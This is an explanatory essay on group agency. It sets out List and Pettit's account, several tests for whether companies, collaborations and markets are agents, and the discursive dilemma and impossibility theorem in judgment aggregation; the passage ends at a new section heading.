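# Group agency: whether companies, research collectives and systems of tools with human selectors are agents

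## What it means to ask whether a group is an agent

Group agency is the idea that an organised group of people, such as a firm, a court or a church, can have beliefs and goals and act on them as a single agent. People routinely speak as if this were true, as when newspapers report that a company wants to enter a new market or that a government fears a bad harvest. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists have long disagreed about whether such sentences describe the group itself or are only shorthand for statements about the people in it.

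Three cases are useful to keep in mind. The first is a company, with a board, managers, employees and shareholders who mostly never meet. The second is a large physics collaboration, in which thousands of scientists from many universities build one detector, analyse its data together and publish under a common name. The third is a laboratory where AI tools propose results, such as candidate drug molecules, and people choose which ones to test. These tools are non-agentic because they produce outputs on request and do not pursue goals across situations. The people who decide which outputs to keep, fund or act on are selectors. Most people would call the company an agent but feel less sure about the collaboration, and they may have no intuition about the laboratory, which is a good reason to start from a definition.

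### What makes something an agent

An agent is a system organised to pursue goals in light of how it represents its surroundings. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, breaks this into three conditions. The system has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. In List's example, he goes to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and wants some. The trip would not make sense without both the belief and the desire.

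An agent needs representations because it has to adjust what it does when its circumstances change. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) finds it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though one could say it has a purpose in reliably turning to follow the sun, because the angle of the sun is about the only variation it copes with. An agent has to keep pursuing its purpose through more serious changes and alter its behaviour to suit, as does the simple robot that Pettit imagines setting fallen bottles upright on a table. To do this, a system needs something inside it that varies with its surroundings and steers what it does. This is a representation, whatever it is made of. In a company, it might be the sales forecast that the board has accepted.

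Pettit requires an agent to be reliable only in normal circumstances, so an agent can sometimes fail. The robot may misjudge where a bottle lies in poor light, or knock a bottle to the floor while trying to lift it. Likewise, a company that misreads demand, or reads it correctly but botches the launch, may still be an agent.

The three conditions are also fairly easy to meet. List counts various animals and robots as agents alongside adult humans, who also have emotions, hopes and a capacity for moral reasoning. Calling a company an agent therefore does not imply that it has any of these further features. The members of a group may also disagree about its direction, even to the point of a lasting power struggle. On List's view, this does not count against the group's agency so long as that agency is still needed to explain what the group does.

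### Aggregate, shared and corporate agency

A group agent is a group that meets the definition as a whole, so that its goals and representations can differ from those of its members. Most of what people do in groups falls far short of this. Pettit distinguishes three ways individuals' agency can combine: aggregate, shared and corporate.

Aggregate agency is the loosest kind of group agency. Suppose everyone who walks from a housing estate to the station cuts across the same lawn, and after a year they have worn a path. Each walker acted on a goal, but nobody was trying to make a path, and the walkers, their destination and the grass are enough to explain it fully. List makes the same point about the pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment, since treating them as one agent would explain nothing further.

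Pettit's example of shared agency is a rescue at the beach. A child is in danger in the water, and everybody on the sand can see it. Each of them wants to save the child but cannot or will not try alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain into the sea, and each person can tell that enough others will join in, so they form the chain and bring the child back. Unlike the walkers on the lawn, they have acted together on interlocking intentions. Pettit still denies that they make up a further agent. He asks how the group would have acted if there had been a life raft to hand, or if they had been on a hike and the child was stuck at the edge of a crumbling cliff. The way the group is organised does not settle the answer, so one could only guess what such helpful people would have done.

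A tennis club is an everyday example of corporate agency. When the clubhouse roof leaks, the club's rules determine who calls a meeting and who may spend money on what. The same rules would apply to a flooded court or an offer to buy the land. In Pettit's terms, the club has a higher-level plan, a plan for making plans, which the people on the beach lacked. Because of this plan, there is a fact about what the club would do in situations that have not arisen, and that fact can stay the same even after the treasurer and eventually the whole committee have been replaced. Pettit adds that the fact may be indeterminate in some respects and covers only situations that the group's organisation equips it to handle.

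Shared and corporate agency are easy to confuse because organised groups get most things done through people acting together. List considers workers on strike to be individual agents, even if they share an intention and bring about a joint effect, while Pettit counts trade unions as group agents. These views are compatible. The workers walk out together, but the union that called the strike may have had officers, funds and aims before the dispute and will probably have them afterwards. Someone who says that "the workers" forced a settlement could mean the strikers acting together or the union.

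Pettit also separates human group agents from beehives and ant colonies, which pursue discernible goals much as a single organism does. A bee plays its part more or less mechanically, but a human member has to take part intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing that the work contributes to what the group does. Membership need not be voluntary, since someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving still helps to constitute the company. Although Pettit does not draw this conclusion, the requirement would seem to make the laboratory's tools part of its equipment and to limit membership to its people, because a program that returns a list of molecules foresees nothing about the laboratory's work.

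### Agency, legal personhood, responsibility and consciousness

"Is a company a person?" is a bad question because it conflates at least four better ones: whether the company is an agent, whether it is a legal person, whether anyone can properly blame it, and whether it is conscious.

Legal personhood is a status that lets its holder own property, make contracts and go to court. The philosopher Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, surveyed the doctrine and concluded that in law "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. If he is right, a legislature can create a legal person without creating anything that has goals or representations. A shell company that exists to hold one bank account is a legal person, but it would be hard to find anything in it that pursues a goal. Conversely, an agent can lack legal personality, as most human beings in ancient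 Rome did. A physics collaboration based on agreements between universities might also pursue a goal for thirty years without ever incorporating or becoming a legal person.

Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A cat that stalks a bird has a goal and acts on what it sees, but nobody blames it. List treats moral agency as more demanding than the intentional agency of the three-part definition. Someone who accepts that a company is an agent may therefore still deny that it is a fit target for blame. If it is, how much of the blame falls on its members depends on facts about them. List points to their disagreements over what the group should do, and Pettit to the terms on which they took part, since some may have had no acceptable alternative.

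A further question is whether a group is conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the group. List (2016) treats this separately from agency in *What is it like to be a group agent?*. He draws on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts form a whole that carries more information than they do separately. He tentatively concludes that group agents are not conscious, which is consistent with his view that they exist.

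Some people probably resist the idea of group agency because they suspect that it brings the other three with it. Someone who objects to companies having a right to free speech, for instance, may feel obliged to deny that companies have goals. They need not deny it, because whether a company has goals depends on how it works, and what rights it ought to have is a further moral and political question.

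### Where the idea comes from

The problem dates from the Middle Ages. Pope Innocent IV (reigned 1243–1254) held that the Church could not excommunicate a corporate body such as the University of Paris. The university was a kind of person, a *persona ficta*, but it had no soul, so any such penalty had to fall on individual people. In effect, he gave different answers to two of the four questions. But *ficta* can mean either "feigned" or "fashioned", and a good deal of later argument concerned whether corporate persons are pretended or merely man-made.

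Lawyers who took the first reading treated the corporate person as a creature of the state, which created it by a grant and could revoke the grant. Otto von Gierke, a nineteenth-century German legal historian, opposed them. He held that associations were real entities with a life of their own, which the law recognised but did not create. The dispute was as much political as metaphysical, because a church or guild that exists before the state acknowledges it can claim a standing against the state that no charter could have conferred. Dewey wrote his paper against this background. He complained that people were using non-legal concepts to justify conclusions about what was, for the law's purposes, a legal concept.

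Realism about groups then fell out of favour. Christian List and Philip Pettit attribute the rise of the opposing view in the twentieth century partly to the fear that realism would lend legitimacy to totalitarian states.

Peter French revived the question in 1979 with a paper called "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He based his argument on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of an arrangement of posts and levels that shows who takes part in which decisions, and a set of rules for recognising when a decision is the corporation's own. A directors' vote counts as the corporation's decision if it followed the proper procedure and fits the corporation's established policy. French held that the corporation then acts intentionally, whatever the individual directors' private reasons. He improved on Gierke by pointing to a mechanism that an outsider could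 in principle inspect. But he also argued from this mechanism to moral personhood, which tied his case for corporate agency to a case for corporate blame.

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) set the terms of the present debate. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarizes the book's position as two claims. The first is that good method in the social sciences often requires ascribing beliefs and goals to groups as well as individuals. The second is that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, meaning that the facts about the members and how they interact settle all the facts about the group, with no need for a collective soul. List and Pettit also drew on a result about voting, the discursive dilemma, which shows that majority votes on connected propositions can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent.

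Group-agent realism is the view that some groups really are agents and that explanations that ignore this miss something. The opposing view, eliminativism, is that group agency is at most a convenient metaphor and that serious explanations should drop it.

List later summarised the case for realism in two premises. The first is that we cannot make sense of what certain organised groups do without ascribing agency to them. The second is that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we are provisionally justified in believing it has that property. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields for the same reason. To support the first premise, List points out that economists apply models of rational choice to firms, and students of international relations apply them to states. He suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the economist's picture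 of a self-interested rational agent better than any human being does.

The argument is valid, but its success depends almost entirely on the word "indispensable". Economists find it useful to model a firm as one agent, but this does not show that they need to. If an account of the directors, managers and staff explains the firm's conduct equally well, the first premise is false for that firm and the argument no longer supports its conclusion. As List acknowledges, the argument must also be made separately for each group, so showing that firms are agents would not show that physics collaborations are.

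The dispute is still open. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen 2023) challenges List and Pettit's realism and argues that groups are fictional agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research into the evolution of human morality. The question now also comes up in discussions of AI. A workshop description from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, notes that group agency is sometimes thought of as a kind of artificial agency, because people create and shape corporations.

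Judging whether a company, research collaboration or laboratory is an agent takes several steps, in order. One first has to choose a test of agency, since a strict test and a lenient one may classify the same group differently. One can then look for beliefs and goals that belong to the group and not just to most of its members. Even if the group has some, its members' own attitudes and dealings with one another may explain everything it does, in which case calling it an agent adds no explanation. If something still seems unexplained, one should try to measure how much before deciding whether the group is an agent.

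## Choosing a test for agency

We can't observe a company's goals directly, any more than we can another person's, so we have to choose what counts as evidence that a group is an agent. We could look at how the group responds when circumstances change, how well we can predict its behavior by assuming it has beliefs and goals, or whether it keeps its word. Some philosophers start instead from what the members intend. These tests mostly yield the same result for pedestrians in a street, who are not a group agent, and for large companies, which are, but their results differ for many groups in between.

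### Watching how a system copes with change

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Pettit distinguishes two sources of evidence that a system is an agent, its dealings with the impersonal environment and its dealings with other agents. He illustrates the first with a robot that puts objects in a bin. Delivering one object is weak evidence, since a conveyor belt could do the same. The evidence is stronger if the robot changes course when someone moves the bin, or goes round a box put in its way. The goal-seeking pattern then has situational robustness, because it persists when circumstances change. It also needs internal robustness, meaning that it persists when the system's parts change, as when the robot carries on with a worn wheel or a new motor.

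Pettit's test excludes marionettes and look-up tables. A marionette could drop objects in a bin and avoid every obstacle, but the puppeteer does the seeing and steering, and nothing in the puppet would keep the pattern going if the puppeteer lost interest. A look-up table pairs each possible situation with a response. A machine with a long enough table might behave exactly as the robot does, but each entry works separately. If someone deleted the entry for a bin behind a chair, the machine would fail in that situation because nothing else in it would make up for the loss.

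To apply these exclusions, one needs to know something about what produces the behaviour. A subsidiary that responds cleverly to every change in its market may still be a marionette if one owner makes all its decisions. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, denies that a group under a dictator is an agent, because its attitudes are just the dictator's. Pettit likewise allows that one might describe such a group as a single individual who has got other people to serve his or her desires.

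The test is also harder to run on a company than on a robot, since an observer can rarely change the company's circumstances. The observer usually has to wait for a recession or a new chief executive, and then work out whether the company adapted or merely did what any firm in its position would have had to do. A firm that has had ten years of stable conditions gives very little evidence either way. In a formal version of the test, one represents such changes as interventions in a causal model and checks whether the behaviour would adapt.

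### Asking which description predicts best

Interpretationism is the view that a system is an agent if and only if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances one can take towards a system. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its materials and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as its makers intended, for example that pressing the L key will put an L on the screen. From the intentional stance, one assumes it is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

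Each stance has its uses. As Moen explains, only someone who takes the physical stance, and knows that water has got into the keyboard, will predict that the L key will fail. But someone playing against a chess computer will do much better by treating it as an opponent that knows the rules and wants to win than by studying its circuits.

Deborah Tollefsen applied this approach to organisations. She argues that organisations really have beliefs, and that people who explain social life purely by what individuals think will miss real patterns in it. To predict what an airline will do, an interpreter would first ask what a rational airline in that position would believe about fuel prices and what it would want, rather than interview its staff. She might conclude that it was about to drop some long routes. On List and Pettit's account, this works only if the group's beliefs are true as far as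 possible, its attitudes are consistent, and it has members who can act on them.

A test for agency risks counting too many things as agents. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards plants that "want" to blossom in spring, while Pettit is stricter about the sunflower. Dennett also held that a thing is an agent only relative to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. A journalist who knows only a company's published plans may predict it best by treating it as one agent, while a board secretary who knows every director's temperament may do better by thinking about the directors. Unless the test specifies what the predictor may know, the same company can be an agent for the journalist but not for the secretary.

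A test based on prediction must also specify what the group-level prediction is compared with. List and Pettit liken moving from the members to the group to moving from the physical stance to the intentional stance. For a chess computer, taking the intentional stance makes prediction much easier, and Dennett calls the physical alternative "a pointless and herculean labor". But the parts of a company are people, and we already predict people quite well from what they believe and want. The intentional stance towards the company therefore has to predict better than the same stance towards its members, which is much harder to improve on than the physical stance towards a chess computer.

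### Checking whether a group can keep its word

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit sets a stricter test for human groups. He concludes that in practice only evidence of interpersonal dealings can establish that a group is an agent, and that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments. A group with this capacity, called conversability, can state beliefs and make promises through spokespersons, live up to them, and answer for its failures.

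A commitment is easiest to understand in the case of one person. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pettit imagines being asked whether he is going to a game that evening. If he answers that he thinks he intends to go, he is only reporting on his own mind, much as he might report on someone else's. If he then fails to turn up, he has two possible excuses, that he misread his mind or that he changed it. If he says "I'll be there", he avows the intention and gives up the first excuse. If he promises to be there, he pledges it and gives up the second too. Giving up these excuses makes his words more believable, because he has more to lose if they turn out to be false.

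A group can do the same, and Pettit argues that it can hardly avoid making avowals. When an authorised spokesperson announces what a company intends, and the members go along with it, the announcement makes this the company's intention. The company cannot later say that the spokesperson misread its mind, because there was no earlier fact about its mind to misread. To make a pledge, the company also needs a reason to stick to its intention, such as the benefit of being trusted. Pettit thinks that groups can pledge only their intentions. A company can promise to deliver an order in June, but it cannot promise to go on believing that demand will rise, because the evidence for that is outside its control.

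This test therefore requires finding out whether words spoken in a group's name bind what the group does later. A man with a megaphone may tell reporters what a crowd demands, but if the crowd ignores everything he agrees to, he has spoken only for himself. A single broken promise does not show that a group is not an agent, since people break promises too. Pettit tells Carroll that if a friend failed to tell the truth as promised, he would say that the friend could have told the truth, rather than write the friend off as an inveterate liar. Customers and courts take much the same attitude to a company that breaks a contract, whereas it would be odd to reproach a market for a fall in prices.

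A strict reading of the test might wrongly exclude secretive groups. A cartel that denies it exists makes no public promises, yet it may enforce its quotas for years. Pettit accepts indirect evidence of interpersonal dealings, and the members' promises to one another might qualify. In his later account, he says that strictly speaking a group could be an agent without the capacity for commitment, although any group whose members follow a common voice will in fact acquire it. On that account, conversability is a reliable sign of group agency but not part of its definition.

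A further puzzle is how a conversable group could begin. On Pettit's theory, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this hard to understand, because a collection of people would apparently have to be an agent already to take this step. One possible reply is that the founders take it by acting together, as the rescuers on the beach did. For example, five tennis players can jointly adopt a set of rules before there is a club to adopt them.

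### Pettit's dilemma

For Pettit, a robot can qualify as an agent by moving objects about, but a group must be able to make promises. He defends this difference, which may seem unfair, with a dilemma. Suppose some people together display a goal-seeking pattern, but nobody makes commitments on behalf of the whole. Either the members' own attitudes explain the pattern, or they do not.

A market is not an agent, because its behavior is not robust to changes in its members' aims. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, people drink less coffee, and growers elsewhere plant more. The market behaves as if it wanted to match supply to demand, but buyers and sellers produce this result by pursuing their own aims. If enough of them came to want something else, the pattern would disappear.

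The members' attitudes might not explain the pattern, as in Pettit's example of traffic that blocks an ambulance. The cars close every gap the ambulance heads for, and would go on doing so whoever was driving and whatever the drivers wanted. The traffic would look like an agent determined to stop the ambulance. But each driver is steering for his or her own reasons, so it would be a miracle if their separate movements kept adding up to a blockade. Pettit argues that only commitments made in the group's name could get independent people to act reliably for an end that their own attitudes do not explain. If the drivers had such commitments, they would be a conversable group rather than ordinary traffic.

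The argument needs the premise that every member has a mind of their own. Without it, a mechanism the members are unaware of could also explain the pattern, as it does in a beehive. Pettit also describes a flock of birds in which each bird moves towards any food it detects and stays within a certain distance of its neighbours, so that the flock forages successfully without any bird intending it to. He assumes that humans could not form a group agent like this, because we regard whatever we do for a group as our own action, for which others may blame us or ask us for a justification. This seems right for drivers, but it is an assumption about people, so groups with AI parts need separate treatment.

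Even if one grants the premise, the market half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. An exchange may replace every one of its traders over thirty years and still match supply to demand, because the newcomers also want to make money. It could not survive a change in what traders want, but a company would also collapse if its staff all stopped caring about their wages and reputations. A test that separates companies from markets therefore has to specify which changes the pattern must survive. A plausible answer is that a company can change its goals without a matching change in what most of its members want, through a procedure such as a board vote, which has no equivalent in a market. If the board of an energy company votes to replace coal with wind, the same engineers may start designing turbines for the same salaries and with the same private ambitions.

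The other half depends on the claim that only commitments could do this, but competition might sometimes do it instead. If firms that happen to have thrifty routines survive while others go bankrupt, the survivors will show a pattern that nobody planned and perhaps nobody understands. Pettit could reply that the staff still knowingly follow the routines, since he asks them only to play their own parts and accept other people's, however poorly they understand the organisation. But this reply shows only that members must go along with the way the group works, not that the group must be able to speak for itself. The dilemma therefore makes a better case for organisation than for conversability.

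### Conversation after language models

In 2014, Pettit remarked that no robot can do what conversable agents do. Chatbots now produce fluent promises and apologies on request, so the remark should be reconsidered.

Pettit's work since then has mostly been about what language does for human beings. Pettit (2025), in *When minds converse*, argues that our minds are special because we can speak, and not the other way round. He argues that six characteristic human capacities begin as social skills in conversation, which people then internalise. O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, gives the example of two hunters who disagree about whether the deer are in the valley or on the mountain. They cannot hunt together until they settle the matter, so each is under pressure to look for evidence. On this account, the capacity for judgement is a habit of looking for such evidence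 even when nobody else is asking for it.

Pettit's argument is a thought experiment about what would happen if creatures without language acquired a simple one. *Minds that Speak* (Pettit 2019), the abstracts of the lectures behind the book, describes these creatures as "otherwise like us". They perceive their surroundings and depend on one another before they have language. A language model uses words but is not obviously like us in these other ways, so the argument does not show that it has acquired the six capacities. Nor does it show that a machine could never acquire them.

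O'Madagain also describes experiments suggesting that conversation is not the only route to judgement. He and his colleagues gave three-year-olds two conflicting pieces of evidence about where a marble was, and the children did not look for more before choosing. They were significantly more likely to look when another child's choice contradicted their own. Great apes checked again after conflicting evidence but largely ignored a partner's disagreement. If apes can weigh evidence without language, conversability is a poor test for agents in general. It may still be a good test for human groups, because Pettit can rely on the dilemma there.

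Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot Apologies* that chatbots produce the form of an apology because they echo what people say, and doubt that chatbots are the kind of agent that can apologise. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* concludes that either these machines do not really speak or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility. On Pettit's account, however, the words "I promise" were never a commitment by themselves, because whoever makes the promise must also stand to lose by breaking it. Fluent machines make it more important to check for that potential loss, including when the statement comes from a company.

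### Starting from the members' intentions

Margaret Gilbert, Michael Bratman and Raimo Tuomela begin with a group's members and ask what has to be true of them for the group to do something together. Anyone using this approach has to find out what the members intend and have agreed, which may take interviews as well as observation.

Gilbert bases group agency on joint commitment, which people make when each openly expresses readiness to commit, with the others, to doing something as a body. Her best-known example is two people walking together. If one strides off without a word, the other has a right to complain, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment a plural subject, and she allows it to have beliefs as well as goals. Her account therefore admits very small and short-lived groups. It fits a multinational company less well, since many of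 its employees have expressed readiness only to do a job for a wage. Gilbert's commitments also carry obligations, whereas Pettit uses "commitment" as game theorists do, to mean staking something on what one says.

Bratman tries to explain shared action without built-in obligations. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, partly because the other intends it too. Their more detailed plans also have to mesh, so one can't plan to paint it red while the other plans to paint it blue. All this is common knowledge between them. Bratman first developed the account for small groups without a boss, and Pettit's beach rescue fits it well.

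Tuomela distinguishes the I-mode from the we-mode. People in the I-mode take part for their own reasons, even if they want to help the others. In the we-mode, they act as members, for the group's reasons, and share a commitment to its central goals and values. He allows a few "operative" members to decide for the rest, so his account can cover large organisations. But he regards the group agent as partly a fiction, since it has its attitudes only because members attribute them to it.

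These accounts help explain how a group holds together, but using them to test for group agency would produce both false positives and false negatives. The two walkers would pass because they have a joint commitment, although, like the rescuers on the beach, they have no plan for making further plans. A company might fail because hardly any of its employees think of its goals as theirs, even if it pursues a steady policy for decades.

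### Applying the tests to four groups

Robustness is probably the best test to start with, because it follows most directly from the definition of an agent. Interpretationism adds a useful comparison between the group-level account and rival accounts, especially an account of the members. Conversability is strong evidence of agency in a human group, but its absence should not rule out agency.

The choice of test makes the most difference to the string quartet. Four friends who play Haydn on a Sunday evening constantly adjust to one another's tempo and can recover from a wrong entry, but nothing settles what the group would do if the cellist moved abroad. A professional quartet with a manager and contracts for next season can promise a hall that it will play in March, and it can find a new cellist to keep the promise. It is in effect a small company, and Pettit, in *The Conversable, Responsible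 Corporation*, counts corporations as agents in a straightforward sense, unlike unincorporated groups.

In the table, the crowd is the people who happen to be in a street, the quartet is the four friends, and the company has a working board and staff. For the last three tests, "yes" means that the people act together, which may not make them a group agent.

| Test | Crowd | Market | String quartet | Company |
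|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | No. No common goal persists when circumstances change. | No, on Pettit's view. Prices adjust, but only while traders keep their present aims. | Only within a narrow range. The friends can recover from a slip but have no procedure for other situations. | Yes, if its goals survive shocks and changes of staff. |
| Interpretationism | No. The pedestrians' separate plans predict more. | No, if traders' aims and the state of supply predict prices equally well. | Probably not. The four players' intentions predict equally well. | Yes, if company-level beliefs and goals predict better than the members' attitudes. |
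| Conversability | No. Nobody can commit the crowd. | No. Traders make promises only for themselves or their firms. | No. The friends make promises to one another, but nobody speaks for a lasting group. | Yes, if its officers' promises bind what it later does. |
| Gilbert's joint commitment | No. | No. Each sale may involve one, but the market as a whole does not. | Yes. They commit to playing the piece as a body. | Yes for the board, but doubtful for staff who only want a wage. |
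| Bratman's interlocking plans | No. | No. Traders need not intend any joint result. | Yes, without forming a further agent. | Yes for small teams, but less clearly for the whole workforce. |
| Tuomela's we-mode | No. | No. Traders act for their own reasons. | Yes, if they play for the group's reasons. | Yes, if operative members act for the company and the rest accept it. |

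## Finding out whether a group forms beliefs of its own

We need to attribute beliefs to a group itself only if those beliefs can differ from what most of its members believe. Otherwise, a poll of the members would be enough to identify them. The best-known argument that some groups have such beliefs starts from a voting puzzle that can arise with only three voters.

Suppose the three directors on a company's board have to decide whether to fit a new guard to a cutting machine. They agree that the company should fit it (r) exactly when the risk of injury is serious (p) and the guard works (q). Director A accepts both p and q, and therefore r. B thinks the risk is serious but doubts that the guard works, while C thinks the guard works but the risk is slight, so both reject r.

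| | p: the risk is serious | q: the guard works | r: fit the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but the majority views in the bottom row are not. If the board voted on each question separately, it would conclude that the risk is serious, that the guard works and that the company should not fit it. This can happen because A and B are the majority on p, A and C are the majority on q, and only A belongs to both.

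### From courts to other groups

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges and wrote about it in 1986 and 1993. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells one of their cases. The law makes a defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract and his behaviour breached it. One judge accepts only that there was a contract, another accepts only that the behaviour would breach one, and the third accepts both. If the court counts votes on liability, the defendant is not liable, by two to one. If it counts votes on each issue separately and applies the law to the results, he is liable. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox.

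Pettit argued that the problem affects any group that has to base its decisions on reasons, and renamed it the discursive dilemma. It can arise in a promotions committee, or in a group that votes on the questions at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Unless it is willing to borrow, it cannot decide this independently of its earlier announcements, even if most members would like to.

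A group can also differ from its members more than the board does. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety measure. They agree to make the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so a majority of two to one accepts each premise although all three oppose the sacrifice.

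Inconsistent majority views matter to a group when it has to act on them. Townsend describes three television viewers who tell a station whether they want Olympic diving to replace one of two regular programmes. Most want it to replace one of them, but most do not want to lose the first programme and most do not want to lose the second. This is not a problem for the viewers, because a different pair makes up each majority and nobody expects them to have a joint opinion. If they bought the station together, Townsend adds, the inconsistency would be their problem. The directors are in the same position as those owners, because they have to fit the guard or leave the machine as it is, and inconsistent minutes give their staff no usable instruction.

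### Why a different voting rule would not help

One might blame simple majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet four conditions, each of which looks reasonable:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views that the members could consistently hold.
- Anonymity: the result does not depend on which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
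- Collective rationality: the group's views are complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its negation, and they are consistent. List and Pettit's 2002 paper also requires the group to accept whatever follows from its views.

The proof for the three directors starts by supposing that a rule meets all four conditions. Systematicity means that whether the board accepts a proposition depends only on which directors support it. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who those directors are, so only the number of supporters counts. On the guard, p has two supporters (A and B), q has two (A and C), and not-r has two (B and C).

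If two supporters are enough, the board accepts p, q and not-r, which is inconsistent. If two are not enough, the board does not accept p, so completeness requires it to accept not-p, which only C supports. One supporter must therefore be enough, so the board also accepts r, which only A supports. But r and not-p are inconsistent, because the company should fit the guard only if the risk is serious.

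The second half of the proof excludes rules under which one vote is enough and two are not, which hardly anyone would adopt. It also excludes rules that demand a unanimous vote. Under a unanimity rule, the board would accept neither p nor not-p, so it would have no view on whether the risk is serious.

For a larger board with an odd number of directors, one can add pairs of directors, one who says yes to everything and one who says no to everything. With five directors, p, q and not-r each have three supporters, so the same argument applies. For a board of four, one can add a single director who agrees with A, so r and not-r each have two supporters. The board must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

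### How a board can escape

A real board has to give up one of the conditions, and most practical ways of doing so give up systematicity. Under the premise-based procedure, the directors vote on p and q and derive the conclusion from the results. The board accepts both premises, so the company fits the guard even though two of its three directors think it should not. Either of those two could have prevented this by voting insincerely on a premise.

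Under the conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on r, and the company does not fit the guard. This is quick and often sensible, but it leaves the board without a view on p or q. The board is committed to at least one of them being false, but not to which one. If a safety inspector asks why the company left the machine unguarded, B and C can each give a reason, but the board has none. The board also hasn't learned anything that would help it decide about the next machine.

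A sequential procedure takes the questions one at a time and treats earlier answers as binding. If the board starts with p and q, it ends up accepting r, as under the premise-based procedure. If it starts with r and then takes p, it rejects r and accepts p, which commits it to rejecting q, although most directors accept q. If it takes r, then q, then p, it rejects r, accepts q and has to reject p, so it decides that the guard works and the risk is slight. The same opinions from the same three directors can therefore give the company three different sets of beliefs, and whoever writes the agenda may choose between them without anyone noticing.

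In the straw vote with revision, the directors vote provisionally on each question and check the results against one another. When they find the conflict, they discuss which result to give up instead of leaving that to the agenda. They might keep rejecting r and look again at the evidence on the guard, or decide that they have good grounds for both premises and fit the guard after all. The party in List and Pettit's example could do much the same in September by going back on its promise to cut taxes. Of the four procedures, this is the most like one person noticing that her opinions conflict and working out which to change.

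Groups can also give up other conditions. The directors could let the chair decide whenever a conflict arises, which violates anonymity. They could require more than two-thirds support for any view, which keeps their views on the three questions consistent but gives up completeness. On a board of three, this rule requires unanimity, so they would have no view on any of the questions about the guard.

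Alternatively, the members might talk until their opinions fit a pattern that List and Pettit describe. In this pattern, the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is to one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so the majority view is as consistent as that person's. A, B and C do not fit the pattern, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. If C came to share B's opinions, the three would fit the pattern.

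One more escape limits what the theorem can establish. Suppose the board says yes to a proposition only if all three directors do, and otherwise says no. It then rejects p, q and r, which is complete and consistent. This rule gives each director a veto and breaks systematicity, because a yes needs three votes and a no needs only one. But the board's view on each question still depends only on the directors' views on that question. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, study how the possible rules of this kind vary with the set of propositions a group considers. For some sets, only a dictatorship would meet the usual requirements if the group decided each proposition separately. The veto rule shows that the three propositions about the guard are not such a set.

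### Why the votes on r do not settle the board's view on r

Under the premise-based procedure, the directors' views on r do not always determine the board's view on r. On another board, A might accept both premises while B and C both think that the risk is serious but the guard is useless. The votes on r would be the same as before, one yes and two noes, but this board would reject q and therefore r, whereas the original board accepts r.

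With three directors and two premises, the uncertainty arises only when exactly one director accepts r. If two accept it, they also accept both premises, so the board must accept r. If none does, no director accepts both premises, so at most one premise can have two supporters. The employee-owners have a third premise, so as a group they can accept a conclusion that none of them accepts individually.

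List and Pettit call the resulting relation between a group and its members holistic supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does too. The board's beliefs supervene on facts about the directors, because two boards with the same procedure, the same individual opinions and the same discussions could not reach different views. The relation is holistic because it holds between whole sets of attitudes. To find out what the board thinks about r, one may need to know what the directors think about p and q. Under the straw vote, the outcome also depends on what the directors say to one another after the conflict comes to light.

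On this account, a group belief is as ordinary as a decision in the minutes, but it may still differ from what most members think. To look for one in a real company, an observer would need to know the directors' opinions on the reasons, the final vote, and what happened later. If the board accepted that the guard works, and the company then ordered the same guard for its other machines despite B's doubts, the belief would be guiding the company's actions, as a representation should. If nobody consulted the minutes again, the supposed belief would be little more than a written record.

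Holistic supervenience alone does not show that we need to mention the group's beliefs to explain what it does. Anyone who knew the procedure and the directors' views on p and q could predict the board's decision without assuming that the board has beliefs. Kang (2015), in *Can Groups Be Agents?*, notes that List and Pettit claim only that group attitudes are not "readily" reducible to individual ones. With three directors and two premises, the reduction is fairly easy. The claim is more plausible for a company with many committees, in which one committee's conclusions are the next one's premises.

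### How often majorities conflict

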